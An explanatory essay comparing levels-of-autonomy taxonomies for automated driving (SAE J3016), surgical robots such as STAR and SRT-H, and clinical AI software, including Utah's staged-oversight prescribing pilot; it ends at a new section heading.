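J3016 uses an older division of driving into three kinds of effort. Strategic effort is deciding whether, when and where to go, and by which route. Tactical effort is handling the car in traffic, for example by choosing a speed or deciding to overtake. Operational effort is making split-second corrections to steering and braking. J3016 defines the dynamic driving task (DDT) as all the tactical and operational effort of driving in traffic. The DDT excludes strategic effort, so a passenger who only types in a destination is not driving.

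Object and event detection and response (OEDR) is part of the DDT. It means noticing and recognising what is on or near the road, preparing a response, and carrying it out. A system can do only some of this. For example, cruise control that keeps its distance has to detect the car in front, but it may not recognise a mattress in the lane. To reach Level 3, a system must perform the complete OEDR within the conditions it is designed for.

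The conditions in which a driving automation system is designed to operate are its operational design domain (ODD). They can include road type, speed, weather, time of day and location. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. The first edition used the term "driving modes", which SAE later dropped because it left out many of these conditions. A short stretch of faded lane markings does not necessarily take a car out of its ODD, since the system may be able to follow a map or the car in front until the markings return.

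Fallback is what the person or system must do when a failure prevents normal driving or the car leaves its ODD. A person who performs the fallback may keep driving if the car still works. A system that performs it must bring the car to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on the failure and the road, that can mean parking on the shoulder or stopping in the lane. A system may drive well without being able to guarantee the fallback.

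### Five questions, six levels

SAE provides a simplified flow diagram for assigning a level and lists the five criteria it bases the levels on. The criteria can be written as a series of yes-or-no questions, each asked only if the previous answer was yes, and the answers distinguish all six levels.

| Question | Answer | Level and 2021 name | Person in the driver's seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the feature steer or control speed on a sustained basis? | No | 0, no driving automation | Driver, who does everything |
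| Does it do both at once? | No | 1, driver assistance | Driver, who does the rest and supervises |
| Does it also perform the complete OEDR? | No | 2, partial driving automation | Driver, who watches the road and supervises |
| Does it also perform the fallback whenever necessary? | No | 3, conditional driving automation | Fallback-ready user |
| Does it work only within a limited ODD? | Yes | 4, high driving automation | Passenger |
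| | No | 5, full driving automation | Passenger |

Five independent yes-or-no questions would allow 32 combinations of answers, but this procedure stops at the first "no", which leaves only six. The levels therefore don't reflect some features that distinguish real or possible designs. For example, some Level 2 cars brake to a full stop if the driver gives no sign of supervising. This safety feature cannot raise a car's level, because the procedure has already stopped at the third question.

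A system that could drive wherever a person can but needed a person to take over after a breakdown would be Level 3 under the fourth question, although SAE's definition of Level 3 assumes a limited ODD. SAE acknowledges that the division of roles and the range of conditions are separate dimensions, which it combined into one set of levels for simplicity.

### A watched motorway system

General Motors' Super Cruise is Level 2 because it steers and controls speed on motorways but still needs the driver to supervise. It may not recognise some events, such as something falling off the truck ahead. In an interview published by SAE International in 2021, Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, explained that Super Cruise does not guarantee a warning when something goes wrong. The driver can therefore take their hands off the wheel but has to keep watching, and a camera facing the driver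 checks that they do.

None of the five questions is about hands. NHTSA's 2013 scale used the driver's hands and feet to separate Level 1 from Level 2, but under J3016 a driver whose hands are in their lap is still driving. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, uses whether you are expected to pay attention as the test. Newer hands-off systems can also change lanes without a prompt from the driver. This makes them harder for a user to tell from Level 3, but their level stays the same as long as the driver has to supervise.

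### A traffic-jam system that hands back control

Suppose a feature does all the driving in dense motorway traffic while the person in the driver's seat reads. The car comes upon a crash scene it cannot handle, so the feature issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds. The person puts down the book and steers around the crash. The feature is Level 3 because it performs the complete OEDR but relies on a person for the fallback.

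A system that can sometimes manage the fallback without the driver is still Level 3, because Level 4 requires it to do so every time. For example, a car that can pull onto an empty shoulder may be stuck if it fails on a bridge that has no shoulder.

The person need not watch the road but must be "receptive". SAE illustrates the difference with a fire alarm, which people can notice without monitoring it. The requirement also covers obvious mechanical failures that produce no alert. If a tyre bursts and the car pulls to one side, the person should feel it and take over. The person need not notice if the glass falls out of a wing mirror, because the system can drive without it.

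If the person ignores a request to take over, some Level 3 cars stop in their lane and turn on the hazard lights. SAE calls this a failure mitigation strategy, attributes it to the vehicle rather than the driving system, and does not count it as fallback. A Level 4 system can also reach its minimal risk condition by stopping in its lane, so an onlooker might see both cars do the same thing, although only the Level 3 car was designed to rely on a person responding.

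### A taxi with no driver

A driverless taxi that serves part of a city is Level 4 because it performs the whole driving task and its own fallback, but only within its service area. Božović (2026) places the taxis of the American company Waymo at this level in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*.

People may still help such a taxi remotely, and the kind of help can affect its level. Wendling gave the example of a double-parked vehicle that a taxi can pass only by crossing a double yellow line. If someone in the operations centre sends instructions and the taxi carries out the manoeuvre itself, that is remote assistance and the taxi is Level 4. If the person steers it past with a joystick, that is remote driving, and Wendling would class the taxi as Level 3.

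The written standard seems a little more lenient. In one of its examples, a Level 4 delivery vehicle parks itself after a failure, and a remote driver then brings it back to its depot. The vehicle remains Level 4, presumably because it reached a safe stop without help. On that reasoning, a taxi that could wait safely behind the double-parked vehicle for as long as necessary might still be Level 4 when a remote driver moved it, but a taxi that needed the remote driver to reach safety would be Level 3.

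### Level 4 and Level 5

The definitions of Levels 4 and 5 are identical except that Level 4 is "ODD-specific" (limited to an operational design domain) and Level 5 is "unconditional". At both levels the system performs the entire dynamic driving task and the fallback, and anyone on board is a passenger. A driverless city taxi without a steering wheel is still Level 4 unless its designers can remove the restrictions on where and when it drives.

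Level 5 is "unconditional" only in the sense that the car must be able to go wherever a typically skilled person could reasonably drive a conventional car in its region of the world. It may pull over and wait in a white-out snowstorm, since a person could not drive through it either. A car that can handle every road in the United States but stops at the Canadian border for legal or commercial reasons can still be Level 5, because the restriction is not technological.

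Level 4, by contrast, covers systems with little in common. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have met the Level 4 definition for decades, yet SAE notes that a Level 3 system for open roads and bad weather is technically much harder to build. A level therefore describes a feature properly only when paired with its ODD, and SAE calls this pair a usage specification. *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024) turns the pair into a code that lists the SAE level, then the country, the other road users, the road type, the speed and any further requirements. Its sample entry describes a Level 4 feature for American roads, in mixed traffic, at under 60 km/h.

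### What the standard leaves out

J3016 describes systems and imposes no requirements on them. A feature that occasionally needs a remote person for its fallback does not meet the definition of Level 4, but SAE says it would be wrong to call it "non-compliant" or "unsafe" for that reason. The 2026 edition states that the document is not a safety standard. The roles in it are technical, so the level alone does not determine who is legally responsible for a crash.

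SAE assigns levels to features, not to cars. One car might offer cruise control at Level 1, motorway assistance at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and automatic valet parking at Level 4, and its level at any moment depends on which feature is engaged. SAE therefore advises against the phrase "automated vehicle". It also discourages loose use of "control", which has different meanings in engineering and law.

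J3016 assigns people the roles the designers intended, even if they don't perform them. A driver who ignores the road while using Level 1 cruise control is still the driver. Someone who falls asleep behind the wheel of a Level 3 car is still the fallback-ready user, despite being unable to take over. Similarly, a prototype designed as Level 4 stays Level 4 even if a safety driver supervises every trip. Google's 2013 car might therefore have ranked higher under J3016 than it did with NHTSA, if its designers meant the finished system to need no driver.

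The manufacturer assigns a feature's level based on its knowledge of the design, and no test or set of tests can establish the level conclusively. A feature designed for Level 5 does not drop to Level 4 just because it encounters a road it cannot handle. Wendling argued that a company that promised Level 3 and delivered Level 2 would face lawsuits and complaints from competitors. Those risks discourage companies from overstating a level, but it is less clear what would correct a company that understated one.

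J3016 does not count systems that act only momentarily, such as automatic emergency braking and electronic stability control, as driving automation, because they don't change the driver's job. A car with only these systems is at Level 0, whereas NHTSA put both systems at Level 1 in 2013. J3016 also puts conventional cruise control at Level 0, down from NHTSA's Level 1, because it holds a speed without responding to other traffic. When a Level 3, 4 or 5 system is driving, emergency braking is part of the driving task it performs.

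### Whether the levels form a ranking

SAE states that the levels are "nominal, rather than ordinal", which would make them names without a ranking. The 2021 text offers "category" as an alternative to "level". According to SAE, the numbers do not imply that one level is better or more sophisticated than another, or that it will reach the market later. *Automated driving*, SAE's summary of the first edition, had already stated that the levels imply no order of market introduction.

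Other parts of the text are hard to reconcile with a purely nominal scale. SAE lists the "step-wise progression" through the levels among its improvements on BASt's scheme. It also describes the elements of each level as minimum capabilities, and a minimum makes sense only if there is something above it. The five questions are cumulative, since a feature reaches each one only after a yes to all the earlier ones. *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report*, an industry consortium's study that SAE cites, concludes that higher levels include the functions of lower ones and that each step reduces the driver's role.

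The levels therefore rank systems only by how much of the driving and the fallback the design assigns to them. SAE is right that the levels do not rank technical difficulty, as the airport shuttle shows. They do not rank safety either. A Level 2 feature with an attentive driver may be safer than a poor Level 3 feature, and a reader could not tell this from the five questions. Even the ranking by share of the work is less clear between Levels 4 and 5, which differ only in the conditions in which the system can drive.

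SAE also forbids fractional levels. A Level 3 feature that can nearly always bring the vehicle to safety on its own is not Level 3.9, because its user must still be ready to respond. The same reasoning rules out "Level 2-plus", a marketing term for systems that seem almost good enough for Level 3. Wendling saw nothing between Levels 2 and 3, since a person either has to keep paying attention or does not.

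### Objections to Level 3

Level 3 has attracted more criticism than Levels 2 and 4 because its definition includes the expectation that the user "will respond appropriately". *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026), a review of the literature on J3016, cites a 2019 critique by Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan, the engineer behind the ten levels of 1978. The concern is that Level 3 does not adequately represent the driver's actual authority and involvement. A person who has been reading for an hour is formally responsible for the fallback but may be poorly prepared to perform it.

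Researchers have looked to Sheridan's ten levels to remedy problems with J3016. Those levels cover what a machine does if the person doesn't respond, whereas J3016 excludes from its scope what a Level 3 car does after the driver ignores a request to take over. However, Richardson and colleagues found in 2025 that the ten-level scale also causes confusion when people interpret and apply it.

Wendling answered that a Level 3 system must deal with everything urgent by itself before returning control, so it may not hand over in an emergency. Germany has written this principle into law. It meets much of the objection, since a person with time to spare can put down a book and look around. But it does not fit every case in the standard. When a tyre bursts, the person is supposed to feel the car pull and take over without any request.

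*From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021) holds drivers fully responsible at Levels 1 and 2 and not at all responsible at Levels 4 and 5, which leaves some form of shared responsibility at Level 3. It calls Level 3 confusing and a perhaps necessary but undesirable step towards higher levels. SAE did not design the levels to assign blame and does not regard them as steps towards anything, but neither point helps a court decide who was driving.

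### Objections to levels as such

Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe criticised the levels more broadly in 2020. As Kim and colleagues summarise it, they argued that the levels imply that automation grows along a line, that machines simply replace people task by task, and that more automation is better. Stayton and Stilgoe also wanted more attention to the roads, infrastructure and circumstances on which automated driving depends.

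SAE J3016 explicitly denies that Level 4 is superior to Level 2, which answers the criticism that its levels treat more automation as better. Kim and colleagues observe that people still use the levels as a ranking. Numbering them from 0 to 5 encourages this, and the cumulative questions partly justify it. SAE has a better answer to the criticism about circumstances, because every description of a feature from Level 1 to Level 4 is supposed to include its operational design domain (ODD), a list of the conditions in which the car works. But the ODD does not include what a city has to build or maintain to provide those conditions.

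The criticism that J3016 treats automation as simply replacing the driver is harder to answer, because J3016 does assume this. If the system performs the entire driving task, then by definition the user does not. Steckhan and colleagues argued in 2022 that this "all or nothing" control excludes designs in which person and machine drive together. With haptic shared control, for example, both act on the steering wheel at once and each can sense the other's input. J3016 could classify such a car by who watches the road, but that would omit the shared control that is central to the design.

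Wendling defended the strict division as a convention. She said it could have been different, but it is comprehensive and consistent, and without it the critics would lack the vocabulary for their criticism. This is a fair defence of having a shared standard, but a weaker defence of this particular division. SAE makes the stronger, practical argument that if the levels were blurred, the person in the driver's seat could no longer tell from them whether to watch the road.

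Another complaint is that ordinary drivers cannot understand the levels. SAE says it wrote J3016 for engineers, and it has published a simplified chart for everyone else. Specialists can also find the boundaries difficult. Kim and colleagues give lane keeping assistance as an example of Level 1, but the 2021 text excludes it as a momentary intervention and reserves Level 1 for systems that steer continuously. SAE's 2026 descriptors are its latest attempt to clarify the differences.

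Several groups have proposed simpler schemes. In 2021 BASt, whose five degrees were the model for J3016, published one for the public with only three modes. In assisted driving the driver remains fully responsible. In automated driving the car is responsible until it asks the driver to resume, and in autonomous driving it needs no driver. These modes closely match J3016's three roles for the person in the driver's seat (driver, fallback-ready user and passenger). The scheme is easier to remember because it drops the engineering distinctions within each role. But it keeps the middle role, so it still has the problem of relying on someone who has been told they may stop watching. Kim and colleagues conclude that J3016 needs revision but that a clearly better taxonomy is hard to find.

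## Surgical robots and medical software since 2017

Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, observed that nobody had defined levels of autonomy for medical robots. They proposed six, numbered 0 to 5, borrowing the form of SAE's J3016, which engineers had been using for three years. Their short editorial in *Science Robotics* grew out of a meeting in February 2016. Its twelve authors included a neurosurgeon, a White House innovation fellow and a science fiction writer. They offered the levels as one possible framework, to start a discussion, but many researchers now treat them as the standard scale for surgical robots.

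| Level | What the robot does | What the person does | Example in the editorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Follows the user's commands | Directs every movement | A remotely operated robot, even if it scales down the surgeon's hand movements |
| 1, robot assistance | Guides or steadies the movement | Keeps continuous control | A robot that resists when the surgeon moves a tool towards a forbidden area |
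| 2, task autonomy | Performs a specific task | Starts the task, watches, and steps in if needed | A robot that sews a row of stitches where the surgeon has indicated |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Generates strategies for a task and carries one out | Selects or approves the strategy | A powered leg that senses when its wearer wants to move |
| 4, high autonomy | Makes medical decisions | Supervises, as a qualified doctor | A "robotic resident", like a trainee whom a senior surgeon oversees |
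| 5, full autonomy | Performs an entire operation | Nothing | A "robotic surgeon", which in 2017 was science fiction |

### From the surgeon's hand to the surgeon's plan

Levels 1 and 2 differ in how the surgeon controls the instruments. At Level 1 the surgeon has continuous control and guides the tool throughout, though the robot may steady it or push back. Control is discrete at Level 2, where the surgeon gives an instruction, starts the robot and then watches it work.

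At Level 3 the criterion becomes who works out how to do the task. A Level 2 robot sews where the surgeon has told it to, whereas a Level 3 robot produces one or more strategies of its own and the surgeon selects or approves one. The robot moves the instruments by itself in both cases, so an observer could not tell the two levels apart by watching the operation alone. At Level 4 the criterion changes again, to who makes the medical decisions, and at Level 5 the doctor is no longer needed.

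The powered leg is an odd example of Level 3 because it does not offer its wearer strategies to choose from. It fits only because Yang and colleagues also describe Level 3 robots as working without close oversight. A robot can meet either description without meeting the other. A surgical robot, for example, might propose several plans but need supervision at every stitch.

The editorial also doesn't define "medical decisions". The distance between stitches affects whether a repaired bowel leaks, but most surgeons would probably call it a matter of technique. Deciding whether to remove a doubtful piece of tissue is much closer to a medical decision. Many choices during an operation fall between these two, and a robot that makes them could be classified as Level 3 by one person and Level 4 by another.

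Although the numbers and several of the names match J3016, the surgical scale has no equivalent of the operational design domain or the fallback. As a result, it has no clear place for a robot that could perform one kind of operation unsupervised. A driverless city taxi can be Level 4 in J3016, but this robot could not be Level 4 on the surgical scale, which requires a doctor at that level. It might be Level 5, since it would perform an entire operation, but Yang and colleagues suggest that Level 5 could mean a system capable of everything a general surgeon does.

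### When a device practises medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices but not the practice of medicine, which medical societies oversee. Yang and colleagues argue that a robot at Level 5, and possibly at Level 4, would be practising medicine as well as being a device, so no single body would be responsible for everything it did. One solution they suggest is for the FDA to certify that the robot's design is safe and for the medical profession to license the robot, as it licenses human surgeons.

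Licensing may be the harder half of that proposal. In their 2021 review *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues object that medical societies lack the technical knowledge to keep up with complex, continually changing robots. They also found that the American, British and German device regulators had no specific framework for autonomous robots.

A pacemaker already works without human intervention, and nobody would say that it practises medicine. The FDA puts pacemakers in its strictest class of devices, and the mechanism is simple enough for their makers to examine nearly every way it might fail. Level 5 is therefore difficult for regulators more because of the range of decisions the robot would make than because it would act without human intervention.

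A higher level of autonomy could also be expensive. The FDA has cleared surgical robots through its 510(k) process, but it might class some future robots as high-risk, which would require full premarket approval. Yang and colleagues cite a survey of device companies in which bringing a product to market cost an average of about $31 million through 510(k) and $94 million through premarket approval. The 510(k) process took an average of 10 months from the first filing, and premarket approval took 54 months from the first communication with the regulator, so the two times are not quite comparable. A company that expects the stricter process has a good reason to keep a surgeon involved. Attanasio and colleagues describe a common way to do this, letting the surgeon switch on each autonomous feature, but they think it greatly limits what such features can achieve.

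Yang and colleagues considered the variety of medical work the key problem for any scale. Cars all do roughly the same job, whereas the range of tasks, surroundings, technology and risk in medicine is "practically limitless". A Level 3 robot that helps someone at home has little in common with a Level 3 surgical robot. Surgical procedures also differ widely. *Final Report for the Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine* (2026) predicts that autonomy will advance first in standardised, repetitive, image-guided procedures such as joint replacement, where bone keeps its shape and surgeons can plan precisely in advance, and more slowly where tissue deforms and bleeds.

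### A rating for each function

Two months after the editorial, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets standards for electrical equipment, published technical report 60601-4-1, *Medical electrical equipment* (2017). It advises manufacturers on equipment with a "degree of autonomy". A joint group of IEC and ISO experts had been working on it since 2011. They had hoped that autonomy would distinguish medical robots from other medical equipment, but found that plenty of ordinary equipment had some autonomy too. One of their worked examples is the automated external defibrillator, the device on the walls of public buildings that checks a person's heart rhythm before giving a shock.

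The IEC's scheme, like the 2000 model of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, rates four functions separately. The IEC's four are monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting an option and executing it. The report gives three example methods for rating them, which use descriptions, yes-or-no answers and weights. If each function belongs either to the person or to the machine, there are 16 possible combinations, compared with six levels in the editorial.

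*How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery* (2026) describes an assistant for keyhole surgery that generates possible movements, monitors the tissue and instruments, and carries out small manoeuvres within safety limits. The surgeon selects the next task, while the assistant selects only among minor options that the surgeon has approved in advance. The paper places this assistant at Levels 2 to 3, but the breakdown into four functions is more informative than the number because it shows that the surgeon mostly keeps the selection function. The paper aims to make robots better at those levels, not to reach Levels 4 or 5.

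A medical device with more autonomy is not necessarily riskier than one with less. Chinzei (2019), in *Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77*, considers this one of the IEC report's most important messages. The IEC drew on the experience of aviation, where airlines had often added automation to reduce risk, but where it had also been a major contributor to some fatal accidents. Automation can contribute to accidents when operators lose track of what the machine is doing. The report also provides no way to convert a rating from one of its three methods into another, so two manufacturers could both follow the guidance and rate similar devices differently.

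The report's terminology is stricter than common usage. The IEC reserves "autonomous" for equipment with full autonomy and recommends against using "automatic" to describe a degree of autonomy. By that standard, a robot at Level 2 ("task autonomy") of the editorial's scale would not be called autonomous.

None of this is compulsory. Chinzei led the group that drafted a separate safety standard for surgical robots, which contains no requirements for autonomy because the drafters wanted more experience first. The standard uses the term "robotically assisted surgical equipment" instead of "surgical robot", partly to emphasise that the machines assist surgeons and do not replace them. The IEC report has been due for revision since September 2024.

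### Two revisions of the six levels

Other researchers kept the six levels and tried to make the boundaries between them clearer. Tamás Haidegger, a Hungarian robotics researcher, published a revised scale in a 2019 article. *Level of Autonomy for surgical robotics* (2019), which announced the article, explains that he did so because surgery resists technologies that bring new hazards, and international standards have helped new technology gain acceptance safely in similar fields. Attanasio and colleagues instead reviewed the research literature level by level, stopping at Level 4 because they found no relevant examples of Level 5.

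| Version | What takes a robot from Level 2 to Level 3 | What takes it from Level 3 to Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | It generates strategies, and a person selects or approves one | It makes medical decisions under supervision |
| Haidegger | It completes most of a procedure instead of one task | It completes the whole procedure, following a plan that a person approved |
| Attanasio and colleagues | It works out the details of a task and updates them as it goes | It plans and performs a sequence of tasks |

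Haidegger's version mainly measures how much of the operation the robot performs. This is easier to observe than who devised the plan, but it can give a different level from the editorial's. For example, a robot that carries out a complete operation on a plan the surgeon has approved is Level 4 for Haidegger, while in the editorial a person's approval of the plan is a mark of Level 3.

Attanasio and colleagues base their version on a distinction between automatic and autonomous behaviour. An automatic system is predictable and can make only small adjustments, so it fails if conditions change too much, whereas an autonomous system can cope with large changes by planning again. One of their examples of Level 2 is the AquaBeam, a commercial robot that treats an enlarged prostate. The surgeon outlines the tissue on an ultrasound scan, and the robot removes it with a high-pressure jet of water.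 To reach Level 3, a robot would have to extract such details from the images itself.

Their Level 1 is also broader than the editorial's because it includes systems that only give information, for example by displaying the position of a hidden tumour over the surgeon's view. Such a system exerts no force, and under the IEC's scheme it would share in monitoring but not in execution.

One of their examples doesn't fit well with their boundary between Levels 2 and 3. They write that a Level 2 robot cannot define any parameter of its task, but they place an early suturing robot at Level 2 even though, in one mode, it calculated the position of every stitch from an outline the surgeon had drawn. A robot that fills in details within a person's plan is doing some planning, so the boundary depends on how many details it may fill in before the plan counts as the robot's own.

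### STAR, which stitches bowel

The successor to that suturing robot, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), is a good test of the levels of autonomy. It joins two cut ends of bowel, a procedure called anastomosis. Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022) tested a keyhole version on synthetic bowel and live pigs in *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*.

One of the robot's arms holds a suturing tool and the other holds a camera that tracks fluorescent markers on the tissue. When the bowel is still between breaths, the software maps its surface and produces two plans, one with evenly spaced stitches and one with extra stitches at the corners, where leaks are harder to prevent. It replaces any plan that would make the tool collide with the tissue. The operator picks a plan, and the robot places the stitches, timing each to the patient's breathing. If the tissue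 has moved by more than 3 mm after a stitch, the software recommends a new plan, which the operator has to approve. If a stitch misses, the operator adjusts the tool and repeats the stitch.

STAR closely fits the 2017 definition of Level 3 because the robot generates the strategies and a person selects one. *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery* (Saeidi, 2021) called the procedure "conditional autonomous", after the name of that level, and the review *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* also places STAR at Level 3. The team's 2016 version, for open surgery, was Level 2 because it offered a single plan and the operator had to monitor every sub-step.

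| | Stitches right at the first attempt | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| STAR, synthetic bowel | 83% of 118 | 55 minutes |
| STAR, four live pigs | 66% of 86 | 62 minutes |
| Surgeon by hand, one live pig | 57% of 21 | 26 minutes |

On synthetic bowel, STAR stitched more consistently than the surgeons but no faster. Its stitch spacing varied by 26% of the average, compared with 45% for surgeons using hand-held keyhole instruments and 41% for surgeons operating a da Vinci, the best-known remotely controlled surgical robot. The surgeons took 51 minutes by hand and 32 with the da Vinci. The comparison in live animals is much weaker because it relies on a single pig.

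Supervision also changed when the robot worked on live animals. For safety, Saeidi and colleagues had the operator fine-tune the robot's position before the first stitch and approve the firing of the needle, and they reduced the number of plans on offer. The robot still generated the plan and a person still approved it, so nothing had changed on the editorial's main criterion. But the editorial also describes Level 3 as working without close oversight, which hardly fits a robot that needs permission to fire its needle.

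STAR's level on Haidegger's scale depends on what counts as the procedure. Before STAR began on a pig, a surgeon inserted the ports, cut the bowel, suspended the two ends and attached the markers. During the stitching, a human assistant cleared away loose thread. STAR performed most of the anastomosis, which Saeidi and colleagues treat as the procedure, and this would make it Level 3. But the stitching took only about one hour of an operation that lasted about four, so STAR would be Level 2 if the whole operation counts as the procedure.

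### SRT-H, which clips and cuts

In July 2025, a team including researchers from Johns Hopkins University published *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), in which a robot performed part of a gallbladder removal, without any human help, on organs taken from dead pigs. It succeeded on all eight gallbladders, none of which were in its training data.

The system has two layers. The upper layer produces instructions in ordinary language, either for the next task or for a correction, such as moving the left gripper closer. The lower layer turns each instruction into movements of the robot's arms. According to the *SRT-H* (2025) project page, the team trained both layers on about 18,000 demonstrations from more than 30 gallbladders. In some demonstrations, the demonstrators deliberately put the robot in a bad position, such as a missed grip, and then showed how to recover.

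Recovery matters because small failures add up over a long procedure. *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset of such demonstrations, divides the clipping and cutting phase into 17 tasks. If a robot succeeded at each task 99% of the time and could not recover from mistakes, it would complete all 17 about 84% of the time (0.99¹⁷). In one recorded trial, the clip applier moved to clip two tubes at once, and the upper layer redirected it to one.

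Eight successes in eight attempts is impressive, but the sample is small. A robot that failed 30% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The organs had also been removed from the animals, so they did not move with breathing, and the team used red dye to imitate blood.

SRT-H is difficult to place on any version of the six levels. On Haidegger's scale it would probably be Level 2, because clipping and cutting is one phase of the operation. It does not quite meet the editorial's definition of Level 3, since no surgeon selected or approved a strategy. It also does not seem to be Level 4, because it made no obvious medical decisions, such as whether to remove the gallbladder. SRT-H did perform a sequence of tasks and change course when necessary, but Attanasio and colleagues would also expect a Level 4 robot to interpret scans and devise the treatment,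 which it did not do. Kim, Chen and colleagues call their result "step-level autonomy", a term that appears in none of these scales.

SRT-H could rank below STAR even though it needed less help. In defining Level 3, the editorial assumes that a robot able to plan will submit its plan to a person. That assumption does not fit a robot that does a narrow job without submitting a plan.

### Surgical robots in 2026

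News reports can make a robot sound more autonomous than it is. In July 2026, humanoid robots operated on pigs (ABC News, *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time*, 2026). Human surgeons controlled the robots' movements from a distance, so the robots were Level 0 on the 2017 scale, but the New York Sun's headline was *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough* (Curl, 2026). A robot's level does not depend on whether it looks like a person or how far the surgeon is from the patient.

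Autonomous surgery on soft tissue still happens mostly in university laboratories. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026), a paper on removing kidney tumours, identifies only three earlier studies in which a robot autonomously removed a three-dimensional mass resembling a tumour. According to the review *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, no Level 4 robot has reached patients.

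### Software that doctors bill for

Scales for medical software describe who interprets the data and who acts on the conclusion. The distinction between continuous and discrete control does not help classify a program that analyzes medical images, because the program has no instruments to control.

The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes that US doctors use to bill for their services. In 2022 it added a taxonomy, *Appendix S*, for services in which a machine does some of the work. The taxonomy classifies the work that the machine does, whatever the technology, and the AMA deliberately did not define "artificial intelligence" in it.

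| Class | What the software does | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Detects relevant data, without analysing it | Interprets the data and reports |
| Augmentative | Analyses or measures the data in a clinically meaningful way | Interprets the output and reports |
| Autonomous, level I | Draws a conclusion and offers options for diagnosis or treatment | Decides whether to act on them |
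| Autonomous, level II | Draws a conclusion and initiates the next step, with an alert | May override it |
| Autonomous, level III | Draws a conclusion and initiates treatment | Must take the initiative to contest it |

A program that marks a suspicious spot on a scan is assistive, and one that also measures the spot is augmentative. A doctor still has to interpret the result in both cases. Software is autonomous when it reaches a clinical conclusion without a doctor taking part at the time.

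The three autonomous levels differ in what happens if the doctor does nothing. At level I, the software's conclusion has no effect unless the doctor acts on it. At level II, the software goes ahead but alerts the doctor and gives them an opportunity to override it. At level III, it goes ahead without that alert or opportunity. In their 1978 scale, Sheridan and Verplank distinguished in much the same way between suggesting, acting after a chance to veto, and acting first. Software at level I is classed as autonomous even though it may only give an opinion.

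### Levels for clinical AI

Danielle Bitterman, Hugo Aerts and Raymond Mak adapted the driving levels more directly in *Approaching autonomy in medical artificial intelligence* (2020). On their five-level scale, the software presents data at Level 1 and supports a clinician's decision at Level 2. From Level 3 upwards the software makes the decision. At Level 3 a clinician is available as a back-up, while at Level 4 the software needs no back-up but works only for certain patients or conditions. Level 5 has no such limits.

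Bitterman, Aerts and Mak kept J3016's concepts of fallback and restricted conditions, which Yang and colleagues left out. The Bitterman scale can therefore classify software that does one narrow job without supervision.

An eye-screening system shows how much the two software scales can differ. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, since renamed LumineticsCore, to detect diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software reports whether it has found more than mild disease, without a specialist looking at the photographs first. If it has, the patient should see an eye specialist, and if not, return for another test in a year.

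Under the AMA's taxonomy, this is an autonomous service, apparently at level I, because the software does not itself make the appointment or begin treatment. On the scale of Bitterman, Aerts and Mak, it would be Level 4, since it reaches its conclusion without a clinician as back-up, but only for one disease in one group of patients. The product has the lowest autonomous grade on one scale and the second-highest level on the other because the AMA grades what happens after the conclusion, whereas Bitterman, Aerts and Mak consider whether a clinician backs up the conclusion.

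Even the AMA's grade is less certain when the result is negative. A positive result has no effect until somebody arranges a visit to a specialist, whereas a negative one takes effect without any action, because the patient goes home and doesn't return for a year. In the trial that supported authorisation, Michael Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) found that the software detected about 87% of patients who had more than mild disease. The other 13% would have received false reassurance, and a doctor would have had to take the initiative to question it, as in the AMA's description of level III.

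### Oversight that loosens with experience

These scales all assign levels based on what a system does and what people do around it. Utah also considers how many patients the system has already treated. On October 5, 2026, the state began a pilot in which software from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatment to new patients without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), the software may choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, and doctors check its work in three stages.

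| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews the decisions afterwards |
| From 501 | Checks a sample every week |

The software assesses acne and picks a treatment in the same way for every patient, but its classification changes at patient 101. For the first 100 patients, it is at the AMA's autonomous level I, because a prescription has no effect until a doctor approves it. After that it is at level III, because the prescription goes out without prior approval and a doctor who disagrees has to intervene. The pilot skips level II, at which a doctor could override each prescription before it took effect. On the scale of Bitterman, Aerts and Mak, the software would similarly move from decision support at Level 2 to something like Level 4.

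Hospitals treat trainee surgeons similarly, giving them more independence as they gain experience with the same operation. The arrangement also resembles the licence that Yang and colleagues imagined for robotic surgeons, because the software must practise under supervision before it may work alone.

The more patients the early stages include, the lower the error rate they can rule out. If doctors found no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). After 500 without an error, the limit would be about 0.6%. Both figures assume that the doctors catch every error and that later patients resemble the earlier ones. The thresholds are also based on the number of patients, not the number of correct decisions, so reaching patient 101 is evidence of safety only if doctors have had little to correct.

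From patient 501 on, most prescriptions reach patients without a doctor looking at them. The short list of skin treatments limits the harm a mistake could do. With more dangerous drugs, an error rate of 0.6% might be too high, and the same thresholds would end the need for a doctor's approval too early.

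## Whether a level of autonomy can include moral judgment

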